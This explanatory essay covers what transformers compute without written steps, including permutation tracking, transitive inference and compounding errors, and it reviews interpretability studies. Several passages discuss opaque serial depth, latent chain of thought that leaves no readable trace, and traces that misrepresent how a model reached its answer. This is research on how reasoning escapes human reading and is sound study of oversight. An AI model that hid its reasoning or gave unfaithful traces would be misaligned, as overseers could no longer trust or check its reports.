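The difficulty of a swap problem depends on the number of people. With three people, as in the example with the ball, the book and the cup, or with four, a constant-depth circuit can handle any number of swaps. The problem first becomes NC<sup>1</sup>-complete with five people. Swapping two people at a time is no easier than general rearrangement, because swaps can build every permutation.

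| Task | Can constant depth handle every length? |
|---|---|
| Sort a list of numbers | Yes |
| Follow swaps among three or four people | Yes |
| Follow swaps among five or more people | No, if TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> |
| Compare two people from shuffled neighbor relations | No, if TC<sup>0</sup> ≠ NC<sup>1</sup> |

The table describes what some network could compute with ideal weights. Training may not find those weights, so the table can't be used to predict where written steps will raise accuracy.

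### Composing in order and composing in pairs

A network can also get much further within its fixed depth if it does not work through the operations from left to right. Suppose that five books, A to E, stand on a shelf. We can write an instruction as five digits, where the first digit is the place to which the first book moves, the second digit is the place to which the second book moves, and so on. The instruction 21345 then swaps the first two books. Carrying out four instructions in order gives:

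| Instruction | Shelf afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 21345 | B A C D E |
| 23145 | C B A D E |
| 14325 | C D A B E |
| 12534 | C D B E A |

Each row depends on the row above it, so this takes four rounds.

Alternatively, we can combine the instructions before moving any books. The first instruction moves the book in place 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3. The combined instruction therefore starts with 3, and working out the other digits gives 32145. The third and fourth instructions combine in the same way into 13524. These two calculations don't depend on each other, so they can happen at the same time. A second round combines 32145 and 13524 into 53124, which sends A to place 5, B to place 3, C to place 1, D to place 2 and E to place 4. The shelf again reads C D B E A.

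This works because composition is associative: the grouping doesn't affect the result, although the order does. Each extra round doubles the number of instructions covered, so a thousand instructions need ten rounds. The method follows the rules of composition, but it doesn't require computing how the shelf looked after the third instruction.

Another shortcut gives part of the answer. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Finding the parity of a sequence only requires counting its odd instructions. Here 21345 and 14325 are single swaps and the other two instructions take two swaps each, so the total is even. That rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements without composing the instructions.

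### What networks learn to do in a single pass

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which of these methods trained networks use. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects and another million for five objects. They then trained language models to give the arrangement after each permutation. The models did not read their own earlier answers, so each answer came from a single pass. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and twelve layers.

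They examined the network's internal values using probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier used to recover some fact, here the current arrangement or its parity, from the values at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses it. The researchers change the first permutation in a sequence and run the network on both versions. They then rerun the changed version while copying in some internal values from the original run. If the answer moves back towards the original one, the copied values were part of the computation.

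The methods of composition predict different patterns. A network that handled one more permutation per layer would get only to about the twelfth permutation in twelve layers. In a network that works in pairs, the stretch covered at each position doubles from layer to layer:

P(t, l) = P(t − 2<sup>l−1</sup>, l − 1) · P(t, l − 1)

where P(t, l) is the combined effect, after layer l, of the last 2<sup>l</sup> permutations up to position t. Seven such layers are enough for 100 permutations.

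Both kinds of evidence matched the doubling pattern for three and five objects. Some models seemed to use pairwise composition alone. In others, probes could read the parity of the arrangement from fairly early layers, and the rest of the answer emerged in later layers, following the doubling pattern. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation or, for three objects, of the constant-depth method that would have solved the whole problem without doubling.

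Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. About half of the GPT-2 models learned plain pairwise composition and the rest learned the parity version. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn plain pairwise composition, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity version. Training a model on parity first reliably led it to learn the parity version.

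Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences and much worse beyond it, although the plain pairwise models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. Depth is unlikely to be the cause, because twelve rounds of doubling would cover 4,096 permutations, far more than the 100 in training. The networks seem to have learned a version of pairwise composition that works only for about the lengths they were trained on.

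Li and colleagues describe their patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of a mechanism, so the real computation may be more complicated than the formula. The models were also trained specifically on this task, so the result doesn't show how a general model would handle a story about people trading objects. But it does undermine the assumption that a model must work through the swaps one at a time to solve a swap problem. If a model composed the swaps in pairs and then wrote out the arrangements in order, every line of its trace could be correct, but the trace would still misrepresent how the model reached the final arrangement.

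### A circuit for updating a written state

When the previous arrangement is already written down, the network has to find the next permutation, read that arrangement and work out a single new arrangement.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied small transformers trained to write the state after every input. Their hardest task, which uses the 60 even permutations of five objects, is still NC<sup>1</sup>-complete, and tracking parity doesn't help because every permutation is even. When it wrote down the states, the transformer learned sequences with about 100 times as many inputs as it had layers.

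To test whether the network relied on patterns in the inputs, the researchers divided the permutations into types, trained it on sequences that each used only one type, and tested it on sequences that mixed them. The network stayed accurate. Its training had included every combination of old state and next permutation but no mixed sequences, so it was probably using the written state and not some property of the sequence as a whole.

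Activation patching located most of the computation in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. An early layer encodes the next permutation, attention carries it to the position of the last written state, and the late layers produce the new state. The 60 states and 60 permutations form 3,600 pairs, and 60 of those pairs lead to any given new state. Individual neurons in the late layers respond to the set of pairs that lead to a particular state and raise that state's probability. Zhang and colleagues assigned 90% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to a state in this way, though only 15.5% matched their set perfectly.

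They describe the result as a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. As expected if the network contains one, inputs with very different histories almost always activated the same neurons when they led to the same state, and similar inputs almost always activated different neurons when they led to different states. This is some of the best evidence that a network can apply the same rule at every written step, although the rule looks more like a large table of stored cases than a general procedure for composing permutations.

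The network also depended on the last written state, as such an automaton should. When the researchers replaced that state with a wrong one, the network got the next state right only 1.7% of the time. Errors further back made almost no difference. After training on traces with wrong states, however, accuracy rose to 89.6%, and probes could find the true previous state inside the network even though the written one was wrong. In another experiment, the training traces left out some states, and probes found the state the network was about to write and the two after it. The same architecture can therefore learn to use the written state as its memory, or to keep a partly separate record and compute states before writing them. How language models respond to wrong content in traces is a separate question.

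These experiments also help explain why real steps do more than filler. A row of dots is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Extra dots let the network compute at more positions in parallel, but every path to the answer still passes through the same number of layers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a transformer with meaningless pause tokens handled somewhat longer sequences than a standard one before it failed. Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved results on small systems of equations, which is compatible with this because short problems fall well within the depth limit.

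### Learning the same step at every length

A network that applies one transition repeatedly should handle a longer sequence by applying it more times. Zhang and colleagues trained their network on sequences of up to 20 inputs, and its accuracy fell from 98% at length 21 to 53% at length 23 and 9% at length 25. At length 30 it got no whole sequence right. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates an internal state after every input, made no errors at any of these lengths.

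*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem by how much training data a network needs. The main task was addition modulo m, in which the total starts again from zero whenever it reaches m. For the inputs 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. Some networks learned to give only the final total. Others wrote all the running totals after reading the whole input, which is the chain-of-thought format. A third group gave each total at the position of its input and never read the totals back, much like the models of Li and colleagues.

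Writing down the totals made modular addition much easier to learn. For m = 5 and lengths of up to 5, a six-layer transformer needed about 2,600 examples when it gave only the answer and 148 when it wrote the totals. For lengths of up to 20, it never learned to give the answer alone. It needed about 1,700 examples with chain of thought, compared with 2 million when it gave the totals without reading them back. The limit on constant depth cannot explain this advantage, because modular addition is in TC<sup>0</sup> and one pass could in principle handle any length.

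However, the transformers seemed to learn little that carried over from one length to another. Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor

κ = (N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub> + … + N<sub>L</sub>) / N<sub>joint</sub>

where N<sub>n</sub> is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N<sub>joint</sub> is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L with one network. If practice at one length helps at the others, κ is above 1. For transformers with chain of thought and lengths of up to 10, it was 0.28. Nine separate networks needed roughly 300 examples between them, while a single network for all nine lengths needed about 1,100. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM had factors far above 1 in the formats that suited them, and high factors went together with success on lengths beyond those in training.

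This finding and the automaton described by Zhang and colleagues could both be right, although they appear to conflict. To update a total, a network must find the next input and add it. When every problem has five inputs, the next input is always five places before the total the network is about to write. The network can learn that distance and ignore everything else about position. When lengths vary, so does the distance, and the network needs another way to find the input. It could therefore use the same addition circuit for every length but still have to learn separately, for each length, where the input is. Ebrahimi and colleagues inferred sharing from how much data the networks needed and did not test this explanation.

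Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give a theoretical reason to expect this trouble. The result about written steps shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training on short traces will produce one that also works on long traces. They analyze an idealized form of learning in which the network is given all traces up to some length and must then continue correctly on longer ones. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, such generalization is impossible for problems outside TC<sup>0</sup>, even with chain of thought. Composing permutations of five objects is such a problem if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ.

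They attribute the difficulty to copying text that contains repeats and to finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times. They propose a change of format for each. For copying, they add a signpost, a unique label such as a number, to each item in the problem and repeat the label in the trace. The network can then match labels instead of working out a distance. For changing values, they record each change, for instance "from 1 to 0", where an ordinary trace would record only the new value. The network can then find the current value by counting, since it is the one that has been entered more often than left.

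With both changes and a vocabulary of labels that grows with the problem, Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn, in this idealized sense, to simulate any computer program. The improvement was more modest in practice, when they trained small transformers on five-object problems with up to 30 permutations. Signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well extended it further. These results come from the three best training runs in each condition, so a typical run may do worse. Signposts also generally helped Llama, Mistral and Qwen models when they appeared only in a prompt's worked examples, particularly on longer problems.

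Needing labels is weak evidence against rule following, since a person checking a long column of figures by hand would also find line numbers helpful. But a model that needs them can have the right rule for updating the state and still fail on a long problem because it lost its place. Models can also make mistakes in the update itself. In a simplified version of the permutation task, networks with labels still made such mistakes on longer problems, and recording the changes corrected them.

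### How much sequential work can stay unwritten

Constant depth is a statement about a whole family of problems. For a number that describes a particular model, we can use opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

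Depth here is measured in elementary operations. Multiplying two numbers takes one step, and adding n numbers takes about log<sub>2</sub> n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. By this count, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Each layer uses many of these small operations, so the larger figure doesn't mean that the model can carry out 11,662 swaps in one pass.

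The formula for the largest model is more informative than the total:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 · log<sub>2</sub> T

where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of a swap problem doubles the number of swaps, but adds only 20 to the bound. A recurrent network is different, because its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The measure depends on what we count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific and fairly permissive standard. Roughly, a written token counts as readable if its meaning came from training on human-readable material and nobody has since repurposed it to carry another kind of data. Across models with public weights, the resulting depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the depth unchanged, even if the training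 makes traces impossible to understand in practice. A low depth therefore limits how long a model can compute without writing, but does not guarantee that its written account is faithful or even legible.

Some designs would raise the depth considerably. In latent chain of thought, for example, the model feeds its internal values back to its first layer without turning them into words. Each repetition adds another full pass through the layers, so in theory a model could track a long series of swaps without leaving a readable trace.

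Small models don't necessarily use the extra depth in this way. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer on a chain of calculations with the rule

s<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>t−1</sub> · x<sub>t</sub> + 1 (mod 50)

where x<sub>t</sub> is the next input and s<sub>t</sub> is the new state. The network had six latent thoughts before its answer. On chains of two or three steps, the researchers could find the intermediate states in those thoughts. From four steps on, they could reliably find only the last one or two, so the network was no longer representing the whole chain.

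Liang and Pan's explanation is that some of these steps erase information. If x<sub>t</sub> is 25, for example, the new state is either 1 or 26, depending only on whether the old state was even or odd. A network can often skip the early part of such a chain. When Liang and Pan used a prime modulus, every step with a nonzero input became reversible, so the early inputs continued to affect the answer. Accuracy dropped and the intermediate states mostly disappeared. Swaps are also reversible, so if the explanation carries over, swap problems are among the tasks where this form of latent reasoning is least likely to work, at least in small networks.

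### Recent tests without written steps

In Lee's experiments, Qwen3.8-27B had to give the result of two permutations of five objects. It was correct in 96 of 100 cases with written steps and in 3 of 100 without visible reasoning, when it typically repeated the latest permutation as if it were the new state. A much smaller Qwen model was right 99% of the time after one permutation and less than 1% of the time after two.

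The depth limit can't explain these failures, since a few layers are enough to compose two permutations. The models of Li and colleagues had far fewer parameters and handled 100 permutations in one pass, but they had trained on 900,000 sequences of this kind. Qwen had probably never learned to compose this notation internally and could do so only by writing. It could still read the permutations. Lee trained a small component to read each one from inside the smaller Qwen model and had an ordinary program compose them, and the combination processed all 299 sequences of 43,687 permutations correctly.

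The strongest models now manage much more without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on tasks that they had to answer directly. In N-hop lookup, the result of each lookup is the starting point for the next, much as in a shuffled chain of neighbor relations. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a perfect score for Astra on chains of up to ten lookups. Other puzzles remained difficult:

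| Task, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

The post also estimates Astra's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, but it should carry little weight. Astra scored so highly on many of the tests that the usual method gave no sensible upper limit, so the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. One reader objected that the real data gave no good reason to expect Astra to fail every task of a few hours. The scores on individual tasks are better evidence, and they are so uneven that a single figure may not mean much.

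Astra's improvement probably does not come from a much deeper network. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A factor of two could still matter a good deal, since even one more round of pairwise composition doubles the number of steps covered. But the comparison between Qwen and the small models of Li and colleagues suggests that training can greatly affect how much of its depth a network uses. A correct trace from a model like Astra on a chain of ten relations is weak evidence that the model needed the trace, because it could well have given the answer before writing the first line.

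## Two ways to judge an order: comparing stored ranks and chaining the given relations

A model that answers an ordering question correctly before writing anything may have chained the premises internally, or it may have answered without chaining them. People who judge that a windmill is larger than a toaster, for instance, probably just compare their rough ideas of the two sizes. Russin and colleagues describe such comparison and step-by-step chaining as two algorithms, and tested small transformers, people and language models for signs of each.

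### The two algorithms

Suppose nine people of different heights, A to I, are listed from tallest to shortest. We learn the order only from eight facts about adjacent pairs, such as "C is taller than D".

The geometric method turns these facts into ranks before we answer any questions. We assign 0 to anyone, say D. Counting up from D, we assign 1 to C, 2 to B and 3 to A. Counting down from D, we assign −1 to E, and continue until I has −5. To decide whether C is taller than F, we compare C's 1 with F's −2. Working out the ranks takes a pass through the whole order, but each later question takes one comparison, however far apart the two people are.

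In the algebraic method, the solver stores nothing in advance. It starts from C, picks one of C's neighbors at random and follows the facts in that direction. If it picks D, it moves from C to D to E to F, reaching F after three steps, and concludes that C is taller. If it picks B, it reaches A after two steps and can go no further. F must then be on the other side of C, so C is again taller. This method works for an order the solver has never seen, but most questions take several steps.

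Only the algebraic method applies the rule of transitive inference when producing an answer. Answers from the geometric method conform to the rule because ranks are numbers, and if one number is greater than a second and the second is greater than a third, the first is greater than the third.

### Why distance has opposite effects

Symbolic distance is the difference in rank between two compared items, so it is 1 for neighbors and 3 for C and F. Russin and colleagues show that the two methods lead to different kinds of mistakes as this distance grows.

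For the geometric method, they assume that the solver reads the difference between two ranks with some random error. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(correct | d) = Φ(d / σ)

where d is the symbolic distance and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. They set σ to 3. For C and F this gives Φ(1), or about 84%. Large differences survive the error more often than small ones, so accuracy rises with distance.

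For the algebraic method, they assume that the solver has a limited budget of K steps and guesses if the walk doesn't finish in time:

P(correct | d) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K | d)

where L is the number of steps the walk takes. K is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. For C and F, the three-step walk finishes within the budget 60% of the time and the two-step walk 80% of the time. Since the solver chooses each direction half the time, it finishes in 70% of cases. It also guesses correctly in half of the other 30%, for an accuracy of 85%.

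Averaging over all pairs among the seven people in the middle gives:

| Symbolic distance | Comparing ranks | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

Psychologists call the rise in the middle column the symbolic distance effect, and they have observed it in people and many other animals. The last column shows the reverse effect. The exact percentages depend on the chosen settings, and the fall in the last column depends on a limited step budget. A solver with unlimited steps could chain perfectly at every distance, so flat accuracy does not rule out chaining. It would still need more steps for distant pairs, so response times and trace lengths are useful measures alongside accuracy.

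### How a network can learn ranks from neighbors

A network can learn something like the geometric method without having ranks programmed into it. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* describes single-layer transformers trained only on comparisons between neighbors in orders of 10, 15 or 20 items. At the best point in training, they could also compare distant pairs, and their internal representations of the items lay roughly along a line in rank order.

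A simplified model of the network explains why. Suppose that the network gives item i a score s<sub>i</sub> and compares items by their scores. To get the training questions right with some margin γ, it needs

s<sub>i+1</sub> − s<sub>i</sub> ≥ γ

for every pair of neighbors. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favors the smallest scores that meet this condition. For N items numbered from 0, these are

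s<sub>i</sub> = γ (i − (N − 1) / 2)

With five items and a margin of 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Neighbors differ by 1, while the first and last items, which the network has never compared, differ by 4. The network should therefore be most confident about the pairs furthest apart, and in the experiments its confidence rose with distance.

Further training degraded both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs, so the published results come from the checkpoint that was most accurate on those pairs.

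The language model Qwen2.5-1.5B has traces of similar lines. Positions along them correlated with rank fairly well for digits (about 0.81) and less well for months (0.41), which makes sense because a straight line can't represent December being next to January. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly found that a model's confidence generally grew with the distance between items for numbers and animal sizes, but not for months or letters. Circularity can't explain the result for letters, since the alphabet has a beginning and an end. Neither study altered these representations inside a language model to see whether its answers changed.

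### Familiar orders and new ones

Russin and colleagues used two kinds of test. In one, the solver had already learned the order of the items and saw no useful premises. In the other, the items were unfamiliar and the premises gave their order.

They first trained ten small transformers to solve ordering problems by writing out steps. For the question of how item 3 compares with item 1, a trace might read "2 is above 3, 2 is below 1", and then the answer, "3 is below 1". The networks then learned one fixed order of seven items from questions about neighbors, without traces. As predicted, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar test, where the networks answered directly, and fell with distance on the new test, where they wrote one to five steps. They also needed more steps for more distant pairs on the new test. The networks had already learned from the training traces how to chain the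 premises, so this mainly confirms that a network that has learned the procedure produces the expected pattern.

The human experiment has a similar limitation, because the instructions included a worked example of how to combine clues, followed by practice problems. Forty people learned an order of seven pictured objects from questions about which of two neighbors some aliens preferred. Gray boxes covered the clues on the familiar test, while the new test showed new objects and all the clues participants needed. Accuracy again rose with distance on the familiar test and fell on the new one. Responses on the new test took about 5 seconds for neighbors and 15 for the most distant pair, while those on the familiar test took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds for every pair. Only 22 of the 40 participants showed both predicted accuracy trends, but 39 took longer over distant pairs on the new test.

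The tests covered 22 open-weight language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The familiar test asked about the populations of countries, cities and US states, the areas of countries and the weights of animals. The new test mostly used eleven common names in an arbitrary order of height, and gave the ten comparisons between neighbors in that order shuffled. Four models had learned too little about the familiar items to do better than chance. Fifteen of the other 18 showed the ordinary effect on familiar items and the reverse effect on new ones.

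These were direct answers, so writing out a chain cannot have caused the reversal. Russin and colleagues suggest that it may occur because a single pass lacks the depth for long chains, or because a method that handles long distances in one pass is hard to learn. They note that the result is surprising in one respect, because a language model has to process every fact before it answers and could in principle have built the ranks on the way. A person who looks up facts one at a time, by contrast, saves effort by chaining, since ranking everyone requires reading every fact.

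The reversal is also weaker evidence of chaining than it appears. At distance one, the premises already contain the answer, so a model can copy it. A model that copied these answers and guessed the rest would have a negative slope over distances one to six without joining any premises.

The models did better on the new test when they wrote a trace. To measure how much reasoning they needed, the researchers cut each trace off after a set number of tokens, up to 1,024, and asked for the answer. They defined the required budget as the smallest number of tokens at which a model reached 90% of its best accuracy at that distance. In 18 of the 19 models with usable estimates, the required budget was larger for new items than for familiar ones and grew with distance on the new test. We would expect this if the models chained the given relations in their traces. However, the slope again includes pairs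 of neighbors, which need little or no reasoning, so some of the growth could reflect the difference between looking up a fact and doing anything more.

Training also affects which method a network acquires. In another experiment with small transformers, Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. The networks did well on familiar orders and poorly on new ones when a few orders were much more common than the rest, and the reverse when all were about equally common. Across a broad range in between, the same networks did well on both familiar and new orders, so a network can learn both methods.

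### What a distance pattern can tell us

The distinction between familiar and new items does not always match the distinction between comparing ranks and chaining relations. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers on orders of seven handwritten characters. When the order was fixed throughout training, the networks stored it in their weights. Although trained only on neighboring pairs, they also compared more distant pairs correctly, and their accuracy rose with distance.

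By contrast, when the order changed for every problem and the premises appeared in the input, networks trained only on neighbors answered questions about neighbors almost perfectly but were at chance on more distant pairs, unless one of the items was at an end of the order. They had learned to find the premise that matched the question and copy its label. Geerts and colleagues point out that this is not exactly a failure of ability, because nothing in the training indicated that the relation was transitive. When the training also included questions about distant pairs, the networks learned to answer them, but showed no distance effect.

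A third kind of training produced ranks for new items. The researchers first trained a network on linear regression, inferring a linear relation between numbers from examples in its input. They then gave it ordering problems with premises. Without further training, it compared distant pairs correctly and showed the ordinary distance effect. The geometric method can therefore work on premises that a network has just read.

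This matters for some apparently conflicting results. Russin and colleagues cite earlier reports that language models showed the ordinary distance effect when the premises were in the input. One of these reports is in *Position* (Rane and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from animal cognition research to language models. Those models might have built ranks from the premises, but simpler methods can also produce the same pattern.

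The most obvious explanation is the shortcut from the height problem, recognizing the items at the ends. In an order of seven, two of the five pairs at distance two include an end item. The share rises to two of four at distance three, two of three at distance four, and every pair beyond that. A model that answers these questions correctly and guesses the others will score 70% at distance two, 75% at distance three, 83% at distance four and 100% after that. Russin and colleagues found that some language models did better near the ends, so they used eleven items and asked only about the middle seven. If the premises were sorted, comparing the positions of the two names in the text would also work. These possible explanations may not apply to the earlier reports.

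| Process | Neighbors | More distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare imprecise ranks | Least accurate | Accuracy rises with distance |
| Chain with a limited budget | Most accurate | Accuracy falls with distance |
| Copy a matching premise, otherwise guess | Correct | Chance at every distance |
| Copy a matching premise and recognize the ends | Correct | Accuracy rises with distance if questions include the ends |

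A distance pattern is useful evidence about which method a model uses only if the questions exclude the items at the ends of the order and the analysis separates neighboring pairs from other pairs.

Some relations, such as friendship, are mutual and so do not rank people. In *ReCogLab*, Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) described friendships to language models and asked about the shortest path between two people. With ten people, most models did well at any distance. In larger networks, they answered reliably only up to a distance of about six. This limit is consistent with chaining, but the task differs from ordering, and part of the difficulty may be finding a path among many possible ones.

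### When the premises contradict what the model knows

Suppose the premises are that goldfish are larger than dolphins and dolphins are larger than whales. A solver who compares stored ranks will answer that whales are larger than goldfish, while one who chains the premises will answer that goldfish are larger than whales. Researchers use the term "content effects" for differences in accuracy between problems that have the same logical form but different subject matter.

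Russin and colleagues produced such a conflict in small transformers by using one order far more often than the others during training. When the premises reversed this order and the networks had to answer directly, their answers matched the premises less often than chance for all pairs except neighbors. With enough written steps, their answers followed the premises, though more distant pairs needed more steps.

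People showed a similar conflict. In a second experiment, 99 participants read eight statements that ordered nine animals by weight, then answered questions according to those statements. Of these participants, 49 read true statements and 50 read statements that followed a shuffled order. With true statements, accuracy rose with distance and the median response time was 1.9 seconds. With shuffled statements, accuracy fell with distance and the median was 10.3 seconds. Beyond distance one, the shuffled group got 83% to 87% of questions right at each distance when the correct answer was also true of real animals, compared with 56% to 61% when it was false.

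The language models had explicit instructions to use only the comparisons given. In 81 of the 110 combinations of 22 models and five kinds of fact, direct answers were more accurate when the premises agreed with the real order than when they reversed it. The models with the best knowledge of the real order tended to do worst on reversed premises. Liu and colleagues also found that performance was best with true premises, worst with false ones, and in between with premises about meaningless strings such as "3x0Bn".

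When the models answered directly, prior knowledge mostly seems to have interfered with the premises enough to push accuracy towards chance. If the direct answers had simply followed prior knowledge, accuracy on reversed premises would have been well below chance. Russin and colleagues rarely saw this in the language models, although they did see it in the small transformers.

Written reasoning often overcame the interference. Accuracy on reversed premises increased with the reasoning budget in 98 of the 110 combinations. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it improved by at least 10 percentage points in 89 combinations. Each model had the same premises whether it reasoned in writing or answered directly, so this is good evidence that written reasoning can lead a model to use information it otherwise neglects.

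A suitable prompt can also help a little when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Geerts and colleagues told language models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle, and to answer only "yes" or "no". All but the smallest model did better with the line than with the circle, and the difference was larger when the premises contradicted real sizes. The line may have encouraged the models to build ranks from the premises, but the circle may also have confused them, because an order around a circle need not be transitive.

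### Disabling each method

Russin and colleagues interfered with each method separately, because behavior alone cannot show that a network uses different mechanisms for the two. One target was the rank direction, the direction in a network's internal values along which items line up by rank. They located it using items with a known order, then removed the differences between items along it in every layer. The network could still tell the items apart in other ways.

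The other target was a set of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers looked for the heads that attended most to the relevant premises while the model reasoned, and called them context-reading heads. They disabled these heads by replacing each one's output with its average. In Qwen3-32B, they chose 32 of the 4,096 heads.

The results for that model were similar for the populations of countries, cities and US states:

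| Intervention | Direct answers from stored knowledge | Answers after reasoning over premises |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Less accurate | Not impaired |
| Disable context-reading heads | Little change | Less accurate |

Erasing a random direction or disabling 32 other heads had little effect, so the two methods seem to depend on largely separate parts of the network. This is much better evidence than a distance curve, because general damage to the model would have harmed both kinds of answer.

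The evidence about ranks is less complete in Qwen3-32B than in the small transformers. Reversing the rank direction in a small transformer made it give the opposite answers, with the largest effect on distant pairs. The same change in Qwen3-32B did not lower accuracy below chance, and writing a new order along the direction moved its direct answers only slightly towards that order. The rank direction contributes to the model's answers, but it probably doesn't record the whole order. The samples were fairly small, with 90 trials for each accuracy figure, and the control for the heads used a single random set.

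Disabling the heads shows that written reasoning depends on access to the premises, but it doesn't show how the model uses them. The model would need this access whether it joined two premises by a general rule or copied them into the trace and got the answer by some other method.

### What happens at each written step

The traces provide some further evidence. A question at distance d requires d − 1 inferences, each joining two relations that share an item. Russin and colleagues counted these inferences in the traces of Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For new names, both models wrote at least 90% of the required inferences within the first 512 tokens at every distance. With reversed premises about US states, Qwen3-32B again reached 90%, but Qwen2.5 fell short, particularly at longer distances.

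In one failure, Qwen2.5 had to judge whether New York had a larger population than Alabama according to the premises. The model correctly derived that New York was above Texas and that Kansas was above Alabama. It then joined the two chains by placing Texas above Kansas and concluded that New York was above Alabama. The premises put Kansas above Texas, but in the real world Texas has more people. The chain looks like any other application of transitivity, although the link between Texas and Kansas apparently came from stored knowledge. So the model may use both methods within a single trace, and we can't assume that everything in written reasoning comes from the premises.

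In one example of the opposite problem, Qwen3-32B joined the premises correctly and reached the right conclusion in its trace, but gave the wrong answer when the researchers then prompted it for one.

Even correct steps may not come from the rule they appear to apply. The main traces for the small transformers only copied premises, so the networks never wrote an intermediate conclusion such as "Ann is taller than Cy". Russin and colleagues also trained networks to write such conclusions at every step, each covering a greater distance than the last. Distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than closer ones, though they should have needed more if the networks had built each conclusion from the one before. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned a shortcut that let them infer distant relations before closer ones, the reverse of the order in their training traces.

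Practice at writing steps did not teach the small transformers to override an underlying order that every training problem shared. Up to 99% of those problems included traces that followed the premises, but when the premises reversed the familiar order, writing steps still did not lead the models to the answer the premises required.

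## Applying a known rule over many steps

A model may have the right rule and still fail on a long problem, since one wrong step is usually enough to make the answer wrong. To study this, researchers state the rule in the prompt and vary how many times the model must apply it. Accuracy almost always falls as the number of steps grows. This could mean that the model was never applying the rule, or only that it sometimes makes mistakes when applying it.

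### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is

P(t) = p<sup>t</sup>

and the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H<sub>s</sub> = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has even odds at about 693. When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the task length at even odds is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that gains that look small on short tests can matter a great deal on long ones.

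They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Their prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals are 88 and then 57. The task requires no planning and no facts beyond those in the prompt. It is easier than following swaps in one respect, because the order of the words does not affect the final total.

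Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to give each total directly. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its accuracy must have fallen, because it started close to 100% and a constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% to produce the same result. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the errors came from doing both while keeping a total.

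### How earlier mistakes cause new ones

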